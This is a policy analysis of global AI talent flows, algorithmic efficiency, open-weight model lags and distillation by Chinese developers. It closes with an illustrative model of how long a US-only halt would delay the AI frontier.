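Most figures on AI talent come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, took a random sample of papers from the 2022 conference and recorded where each author had studied and worked, and where the employer had its headquarters. A researcher at Tencent's American office therefore counts as working in the United States for a Chinese company.

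MacroPolo uses the country of an author's undergraduate degree as the country of origin, so it misclassifies anyone who went abroad for college. A student from Beijing who went to MIT as an undergraduate, for example, counts as American.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The margin depends on the number of papers because co-authors often work in the same place. For a share near one half, it is roughly 0.98/√n, which is 7 points for 186 papers but would be 3 points for 867 unrelated people.

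Two studies have since covered the 2025 conference. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), covered 10,280 researchers, about 40% of the conference's authors, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the main shares, and *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the earlier ones.

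| Share of NeurIPS authors | Source | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | Sheehan and Zhuang | 59% | 42% | – |
| Work in the United States | The Information | – | 46% | 34% |
| Work for American organisations | The Economist | – | – | 32% |
| Work in China | Sheehan and Zhuang | 11% | 28% | – |
| Work in China | The Information | – | 27% | 41% |
| Work for Chinese organisations | The Economist | – | – | 37% |
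| Took first degree in China | MacroPolo | 29% | 47% | – |
| Took first degree in China | InfoCom | – | 46% | 57% |

By the same formula, a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about 4 points for each share, so the five-point Chinese lead that The Economist found could be due to chance. Ma and Yang's sample probably represents more than 1,500 papers, and chance is unlikely to explain the lead of over six points that they found.

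By Ma and Yang's count, about a quarter of the authors work in the rest of the world. That share hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, but its make-up did. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Peking University and Tsinghua University led the study's ranking of institutions, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top group.

### What conference papers miss

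These counts miss researchers who move from universities to secretive laboratories and stop publishing. The Economist notes that leading American researchers increasingly work in such laboratories, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion. Some of China's rise in the counts could therefore reflect differences in who publishes, though the method cannot show how much.

Many authors are also students who have never worked on a large training run. The Economist cites a finding by the data firm Digital Science that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

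Contributor lists for particular models come closer to measuring frontier staff. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a degree from outside China.

### Counting career profiles

Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models and follows their careers through public profiles. In 2025 it found 220,520 such people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The American figure is about 42% of the total for the 21 countries covered. China is not among them, so these figures cannot be used to tell whether China or the United States has more researchers.

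The most quoted finding from this data is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. But Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* illustrates this claim with a chart of net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave in one year, and 900 arrive and 870 leave in the next, the net gain falls 90%, from 300 to 30, while arrivals fall only 10%.

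Net flow into the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These numbers are 12-month averages, and the countries' 2025 values are all multiples of one-twelfth, which is consistent with averaging monthly counts. If they are monthly, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. The 2025 gain is tiny compared with the 220,520 people already there.

The 2025 figure may also be too low. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki assumes that people who have not updated their profiles still live at their last known location. Some recent moves would therefore not be counted yet.

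### Who stays and who returns

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-educated authors who worked in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Similarly, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

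The ten who went to China included two company founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot in 2023, so a low rate of return can still matter, depending on who returns.

Newer researchers seem more willing to return to China. In 2019, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned, and 28% had by 2025, according to The Economist. Both findings can hold because the 87 who stayed already had posts in the United States in 2019, while the newer figure includes people who have just finished their degrees. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) cites recruiters who counted more than 30 senior researchers moving from the United States to China in twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before. They included Wu Yonghui, who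 left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent.

The bigger change is that fewer Chinese graduates leave China. About a third of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities worked in China in 2019, and more than two-thirds did in 2025. InfoCom reports that the share of engineers at Tsinghua applying to American universities fell from 50% before 2020 to 20% in 2026.

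Ma found that the Chinese-educated share of AI researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points in three years. This doesn't necessarily mean that more came. In his study, Chinese-educated people working outside China fell from about 20% of all authors to 18%, but the American total fell faster, so their share of it could still rise. It is also uncertain whether the share rose at all, since KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 38% for 2022 and The Economist found about 35% for 2025.

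The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way. The ratio appears to compare Chinese people in America with Americans in China. It suggests that few Americans would choose to work in China after a halt, but it is weak evidence of whether Chinese researchers would go home.

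### Visas and hiring in 2025 and 2026

The Straits Times also reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. In September 2025, a presidential proclamation required employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. Universities have become more cautious too. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

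China is trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, but it has tightened control over its own citizens. According to InfoCom, Beijing can impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security.

The talent counts may not yet reflect the American changes. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many researchers in the 2025 data decided to move years earlier. By the time of a halt, the United States would probably already be less attractive to foreign researchers than these counts suggest.

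### Stay, leave or face a ban abroad

Most AI researchers do not do work that a national halt would forbid. Of the 87 people who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Few of these 46 would have had enough chips for frontier training. The other 41 worked for companies, some of which, such as Apple and Tesla, have plenty of other AI work.

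A halt could directly affect quite a small number of people. If five American developers each had a team as large as GPT-5's list of contributors, it would affect about 2,400. If 15% of them had a Chinese degree, as at OpenAI, that would be about 360 people. The true numbers could be very different, because the list includes people who do no research and leaves out staff who worked on other projects.

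Many of these people could stay and work on products, safety or cheaper ways to run existing models. Their employers would still have customers to serve and good reason to keep them. But some of this work would help foreign developers if the researchers published it, particularly methods that reduce the compute needed for training.

Foreign staff would have less choice about moving if their employers dismissed them. H-1B workers who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. A careless halt could drive out the people the government would most want to keep. Congress could avoid this by extending their visas in the law that imposes the halt.

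The government could also bar Americans from frontier work abroad. In October 2022 it extended Section 744.6, the export rule on foreign weapons programmes, to restrict Americans' support for advanced chip factories in China. ASML soon told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The rule covers US citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States, so a similar rule for AI training would not bind a French or Chinese engineer on a temporary visa who had left the country.

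### The stem-cell precedent

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England that year, and his move became the standard example of a brain drain.

The policy reduced research by more than the number of departures might suggest. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American research output on these cells was 35 to 40% below the level expected without the policy, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, thanks to researchers at elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. California's voters also approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004.

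This suggests that well-placed scientists first look for ways to continue their work at home, and that foreign partnerships are an alternative to emigrating. Like a national halt, the policy allowed work on what already existed and restricted what came next.

However, the policy withdrew federal money and left private and state-funded research legal. A halt would close those routes, giving determined researchers a stronger reason to leave. But a biologist can do competitive work in an ordinary university laboratory abroad, while a frontier AI researcher needs thousands of scarce chips. These differences make the precedent a poor guide to how many AI researchers would emigrate, though it is still a reasonable guide to how researchers adapt.

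### A few hundred people or more chips

Experienced researchers save a developer time because they know which methods work and which failures to avoid. Suppose a group leaving American laboratories brought knowledge that cut the compute needed for training to a third, which is about one year's progress at the historical rate. If a follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it would gain log 3 / log 12 = 0.44 years, or about five months. That would be a large but one-time gain for a developer that trails by seven months. A leading Chinese developer would probably gain less, since it already has access to much of this knowledge.

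Most of the researchers who left would have far less compute than before, and more chips would help with every later model. If 300 researchers shared a cluster the size of the one that trained Mistral Large 4, about 9,500 H100 equivalents (H100e), each would have roughly 32 H100e. If OpenAI had used only a tenth of its 1.7 million H100e for research at the end of 2025, the 483 contributors to GPT-5 would have had about 350 each.

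Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that chips are not the core of the competition and points to DeepSeek's locally educated team. DeepSeek does show that China can train excellent researchers itself. But that is also a reason to expect a few hundred more researchers to make only a modest difference there, because China is much shorter of chips than of people.

Experienced researchers would matter more in the Gulf, where they are scarcer than money. A few hundred of them could give an Emirati or Saudi developer most of the expertise it lacks, though that developer would still depend on the US government for new chips.

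## Cheaper training, open weights and distillation

A developer that cannot get more chips can wait, because training a model of a given ability takes less compute every year. It can also download a finished model instead of training one, or train its own with less compute by using a stronger model's answers. These shortcuts have weakened American control over the kind of AI that already exists, but they have done much less to help anyone else build the next, more capable model.

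### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Researchers measure this by choosing a level, such as a test score, and tracking the smallest training run that reaches it. If that run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁴ the next, efficiency has improved threefold. Better network designs, better training methods and cleaner data contribute.

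In an early study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the performance level chosen. Better algorithms seem to matter little if early models can reach that level with a little more compute, but seem to explain almost everything if early models might never reach it.

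Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, usually rounded to three. This figure covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind much of the progress since.

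Estimates made in other ways are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices.

### Why newer estimates are higher and less certain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assume that a model's ability C depends on the FLOP in its training run, F, as follows:

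C = k log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared 12 Llama models from three generations. Meta had trained the models in each generation with the same recipe but at different sizes. The average k was 0.168, which means, with natural logarithms, that ten times the compute raises ability by about 0.39. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

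A small change in k makes a large difference to this result. The Llama 2 models alone imply about a fourfold improvement a year and the Llama 3.1 models about twentyfold, a difference the researchers could not explain. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. When they looked at the most efficient models of each date instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

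The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer has. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute (measured on a logarithmic scale). The gains were much smaller in very small training runs. A smooth yearly rate may therefore hide a few large jumps that helped big developers most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the improvement may come from better data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

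The highest estimates measure only how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the researcher tracked the cost of the cheapest training run that had reached that score at each point. The median fall in cost was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. The researcher's overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

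Distillation explains part of the difference from sixfold. Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models because the compute used to train such a model does not include the compute used to train its teacher. MIRI included them because followers can train on a stronger model's answers. Including them is better for judging how soon others could match an existing American model.

Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data show how unstable such estimates are. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4 and came out 21 months later, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell about 2.8-fold a year. The true fall would be larger, because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, came out less than six months later and scored only slightly lower. This implies a fall of about 170-fold a year, but Epoch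 AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

Critics raised similar problems in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. With only the most reliable compute figures, the estimated rates of progress at different scores ranged from 1.15-fold to about 19,400-fold a year. Developers may also have trained newer models with the tests in mind. Some newer models need less compute to train but work longer on each answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, for example, used about a tenth of the training compute of an Alibaba model released seven and a half months earlier and outperformed it, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer.

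The researcher and the main critic still made similar forecasts of how much less compute it would take by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. The researcher predicted a 20-fold fall and the critic about 13-fold, and both thought threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. Their forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis has since changed its scale. The DeepSeek model scored 65.9 on the 2025 version, while the best model in the world scored 58 on the new one in October 2026.

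### How long a tenfold disadvantage lasts

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the compute that a leading company used to train a certain model. If the compute needed for that level of ability falls by a factor a each year, the developer can match the model after

log 10 / log a years.

The estimates above give very different times.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
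|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | MIRI, low end of its overall range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall judgement | 9 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |
| 200-fold | MIRI, high end of its overall range | 5 months |

The table assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. If it doubled every year, even the threefold estimate would give 1.3 years, because the two improvements multiply.

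For a developer copying an existing level of ability, a rate of 10 to 20-fold a year, or tenfold every nine to twelve months, seems the most reasonable. The threefold figure leaves out post-training and distillation, and the 60-fold figure depends heavily on how the researcher weighted the scores.

These times cover only the final training run, and developers use much more compute on experiments. Epoch AI finds this even at MiniMax and Z.ai, which could copy a great deal from others. After a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's total compute might have enough for the run but still not know how to do it well.

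### Why catching up costs less than leading

Followers avoid paying for many failed experiments. For example, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), in 2024. Other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

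Followers can also use a leading model to write training examples, which saves them the cost of collecting or checking as much data themselves.

Sometimes the first model to reach a level uses more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 took an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. No one discovered a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week. A follower aiming for Grok 3's level would seem to have made spectacular progress because xAI had been inefficient.

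Most of these savings are also available to the leaders. Suppose a leader trains with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10, and efficiency improves sixfold a year. After 1.3 years, the follower can use its 10 units to train a model that would have taken 100 at the start. But the leader can now use its 100 units to train a model that would have taken 1,000 at the start. The follower has matched the leader's old model, but the leader still has ten times as much compute.

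Copying also takes time. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of its release must still work out the details and run its own training, which might take three months.

Ideas also flow both ways. American developers read DeepSeek's papers and can examine Chinese open-weight models, and researchers move to rich companies as well as away from them. Only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces a compute gap several-fold but does not close a tenfold gap.

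### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by four months between January and May 2026. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was similar in both periods, at about 7 points and then 8. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag overlaps with the American lead over China. The two measures differ because the open-weight comparison groups closed Chinese models with closed American ones.

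The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

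Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and American companies keep some of their best models unreleased. A comparison in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may exist because outside companies run open-weight models badly.

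Cybersecurity tests give longer and more carefully measured lags. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AISI, compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The institute's estimate of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. It cautions that the tests cover only cybersecurity and do not show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

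More recent measurements are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These tests differ from AISI's, so the lag may not have grown.

Single releases give a misleading impression of how fast the gap is closing. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios notes, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some important benchmarks. But it remained far behind them in British and American government tests of hacking, so its general benchmark scores did not refute Amodei's claim.

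Four months is therefore a reasonable minimum estimate of how far open-weight models lag, and six to eight months is more likely on tasks that developers could not prepare for.

### What a downloaded model gives a developer

A company in Paris or Abu Dhabi that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, remove most safeguards, train it further on its own data and use it to write training examples for other models. Nobody can cut off its access to the copy it already has, even during a foreign halt. The UAE's G42, for example, built K2 Think on a Chinese model.

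A download also saves the company the initial training run, but how much time that saves depends on how many chips the company has. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, a developer with 1,000 H100e would need almost three months to do that much computation, and the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4 would need about nine days. A developer like Mistral saves more time by skipping the months of experiments that led Moonshot to a recipe that worked.

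Less powerful computers are enough for many uses. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. An older model can also be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

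Open weights usually come without most of the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, so a developer can see what worked but only partly how to repeat it. The model is also already months behind the frontier. To go beyond it, the developer needs its own experiments and chips. Reasoning skills in particular take a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and copying another model's answers does not replace this.

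The supply of open weights depends on a few companies, and their release policies change. Alibaba has recently kept more of its best models closed, and Meta moved away from open releases before saying it would eventually offer open versions of its newer models. Baidu moved toward open releases after the success of DeepSeek-R1. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing the weights of their strongest models, developers in other countries would lose their best source of near-frontier weights, while China would lose nothing.

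### Distillation by Chinese companies

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have used distillation on a large scale. The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an AI model that Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

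Distillation is a legitimate technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission and by getting around its restrictions. It says it identified the companies from network addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its findings, but outsiders cannot check the records. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls that it already supported.

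Published experiments show that distillation works, but they don't show who used it on Claude. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on answers from its own R1. The model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on hard science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on competition mathematics, where R1 scored 80%. A developer can therefore copy much of a strong model's ability into a somewhat smaller one, but not into a tiny one.

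The alleged data collection was large enough to matter for at least two of the companies. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were the same length, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek a little over one billion. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude therefore seems too small to explain much of its success, unless it also took data from other American models.

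Independent tests support the accusation only indirectly. Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit it, but Moonshot could have produced the same pattern by training less for hacking than for the popular benchmarks.

Chinese companies very probably did distill American models to some extent, but how much it helped them is much less certain. The Institute for Progress's fourfold estimate and Epoch AI's several-fold guess both suggest a benefit large enough to help Chinese developers stay close to the frontier.

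### Old capabilities and new ones

There is strong evidence that any existing AI capability becomes less concentrated over time. Once a company has trained a model at a given level, others need less compute to match it each year, and usually someone gives away an equally capable model within months. A country that restricted access to today's American models would delay the spread of their capabilities, but could not prevent it for long.

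The same evidence gives little support to the claim that concentration is declining at the next frontier. As training became cheaper, open-weight models lagged by about three months through 2025 and about four in 2026, while the gap in capability stayed at 7 or 8 points. The lag should have shrunk if efficiency gains were closing the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep opening up new kinds of valuable work.

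The discoveries that changed the field also came mostly from developers with a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI developed transformer language models, the rules for predicting how performance grows with size, and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also contributed important methods, including a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts. Its shortage of chips gives it a reason to try risky ideas that could save compute. But testing whether an idea works at full size takes many chips, so a developer with few chips can rarely be sure it has found something better.

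A smaller developer could still make a breakthrough. Epoch AI does not rule this out, especially if the breakthrough were as large as the change to reasoning models. If the new method needed little compute, the American lead in chips would matter much less until American developers copied it. But leaders may pull further ahead if their own models start doing a large part of their research, since they can run more copies than anyone else.

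So far the leaders have kept advancing. If American law stopped them, followers would catch up to today's frontier about as fast as they caught up to earlier ones.

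## How long a US-only halt would delay the frontier

If the United States halted alone, foreign developers would probably match today's best American models within about a year. It is much less clear when anyone would surpass them. The delay from a halt is how much later the world reaches a capability than it would have without the halt. Suppose American developers would have built a system by December 2028 that can run a month-long research project unaided. If they halted and a Chinese company built the first such system in December 2031, the delay for that capability would be three years.

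Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how long a US-only halt would delay the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closest, because it examines how far Chinese progress depends on American progress, but it covers milder measures, such as delayed releases and limits on research compute. Most other published figures describe the American lead, which is only one part of the delay.

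### An illustrative model

The model in this section is an illustration, and its results are not forecasts. It has three inputs:

- L is the lag, in months, of the best developers outside the halt.
- D is how far a capability lies beyond today's best American model, in months of progress at the frontier's old pace.
- f is the remaining pace, which is the speed of developers outside the halt as a fraction of that old pace.

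On the day of the halt, the followers are L + D months of progress away from the capability. They make f months of progress in each calendar month, so they arrive after (L + D)/f months. American developers would have arrived after D months. The halt therefore causes a delay of

(L + D)/f − D months.

If followers are seven months behind, which is close to the measured average, they must make 31 months of progress to reach a capability 24 months beyond the frontier. At half the old pace, that takes them 62 months. American developers would have needed 24 months, so the delay is 38 months. The table gives the delay in months for this and other cases.

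| Lag (L) | Distance beyond the frontier (D) | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 7 | 38 | 100 |
| 3 months | 24 months | 3 | 30 | 84 |
| 7 months | 0 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The delay depends far more on the remaining developers' pace, f, than on their lag. For a capability two years out, cutting the lag from seven months to three shortens the delay by eight months at f = 0.5, while lowering f from 1 to 0.5 with a seven-month lag lengthens it by 31 months.

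Rewriting the delay as L/f + D(1/f − 1) shows why. The first term is the time followers need to match today's frontier, and the second grows with the distance beyond it. If followers keep the old pace, the second term is zero and every later capability arrives L months late. If they work at half that pace, each month's worth of old-pace progress beyond today's frontier adds another month of delay.

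The model applies the same f from the first day, which may understate followers' early progress. They could still copy today's American models and papers until they caught up. If they covered the first seven months at full speed and then slowed to half, the delay would be 31 months instead of 38. Gan, however, assumes a follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap, which amounts to f = 0.5 from the start.

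### Why the remaining pace is uncertain

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this may make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The Chinese laboratory would then work at about 53% of the American pace.

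A developer that slow would fall almost six months further behind every year, or about 17 months from 2023 to 2025. Chinese models did not fall behind at that rate, and their lag averaged seven months over the period.

There are two main explanations for this. Compute may matter less to the pace of progress than Parrack's figures imply, in which case Chinese developers could keep nearly the old pace after a halt. Or Chinese developers may have made up the difference with American ideas, models and chips, in which case they would slow down once the American frontier stopped moving.

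China's reliance on American chips would be a reason to expect a low f only if Washington also tightened its export controls, because a halt alone would not stop anyone from smuggling or renting those chips.

### Evidence that others would keep going

The most direct evidence for a high f is that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models shrank while American export controls became stricter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at 12 to 14 months in the past and, more recently, about two to three months. The argument is that if chips determined the pace of progress, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind over those years.

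Two to three months is at the short end of the published estimates, and six to eight months is better supported. More importantly, the shrinking gap is evidence only about chips. It shrank while Chinese companies were also learning from each new American model, so it doesn't show how they would do without new ones.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests why a small share of compute might be enough. It puts the US share of AI computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, but notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country can therefore keep up on models while falling behind in how widely it uses them. On this view, China's chip shortage mostly leaves it with fewer customers, fewer experiments and a narrower range of strong companies. Having fewer experiments is still a problem for the high-f case, because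 developers find the next advance through experiments.

Interviews with people in the industry suggest another explanation for the lag. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* argues that a laboratory can be months behind without being worse at research. Suppliers first sell training data and practice tasks exclusively to some laboratories. When the exclusive period ends, other laboratories buy them, run their own training and close much of the gap. If this is right, Chinese researchers could do equally good work with earlier access to the data and tasks.

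Chinese companies also seem to benefit from American spending. ChinaTalk points out that frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same products months later at a much lower price. If American laboratories stopped training stronger models, they would have less reason to commission harder tasks. Chinese laboratories could commission their own, but would have to pay the full cost.

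Chinese companies make discoveries of their own. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, though mainly about the dangers of copying, credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient. American developers have adopted some of these methods. This is a good reason to reject the idea that progress would nearly stop during a US-only halt, but it does not show that Chinese developers could replace all the American research they now use.

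### Evidence that they depend on the American frontier

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does.

Recent training methods make the comparison more apt. American developers train their strongest models with reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute, and a follower can train directly on the answers those models produce.

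The reported scale of copying also grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's February accusation covered 16 million exchanges, while its September report described five Chinese companies collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, aimed mostly at software engineering and long tasks. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't measure how much the data helped the companies.

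Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's lag behind the US could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, because followers gain not only from distillation but also from published methods, cheaper data and stolen secrets.

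These estimates are not independent, so their agreement counts for less than it appears to. ChinaTalk starts from the Institute for Progress's figures for the expected lead and the effect of distillation, and Khan has also written for that institute. *America First*, an essay that also expects Chinese progress to slow if American progress does, relies mostly on what its writer calls "a few interesting tweets".

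Chinese executives have expressed the same worry, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate it. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he said copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to originality.

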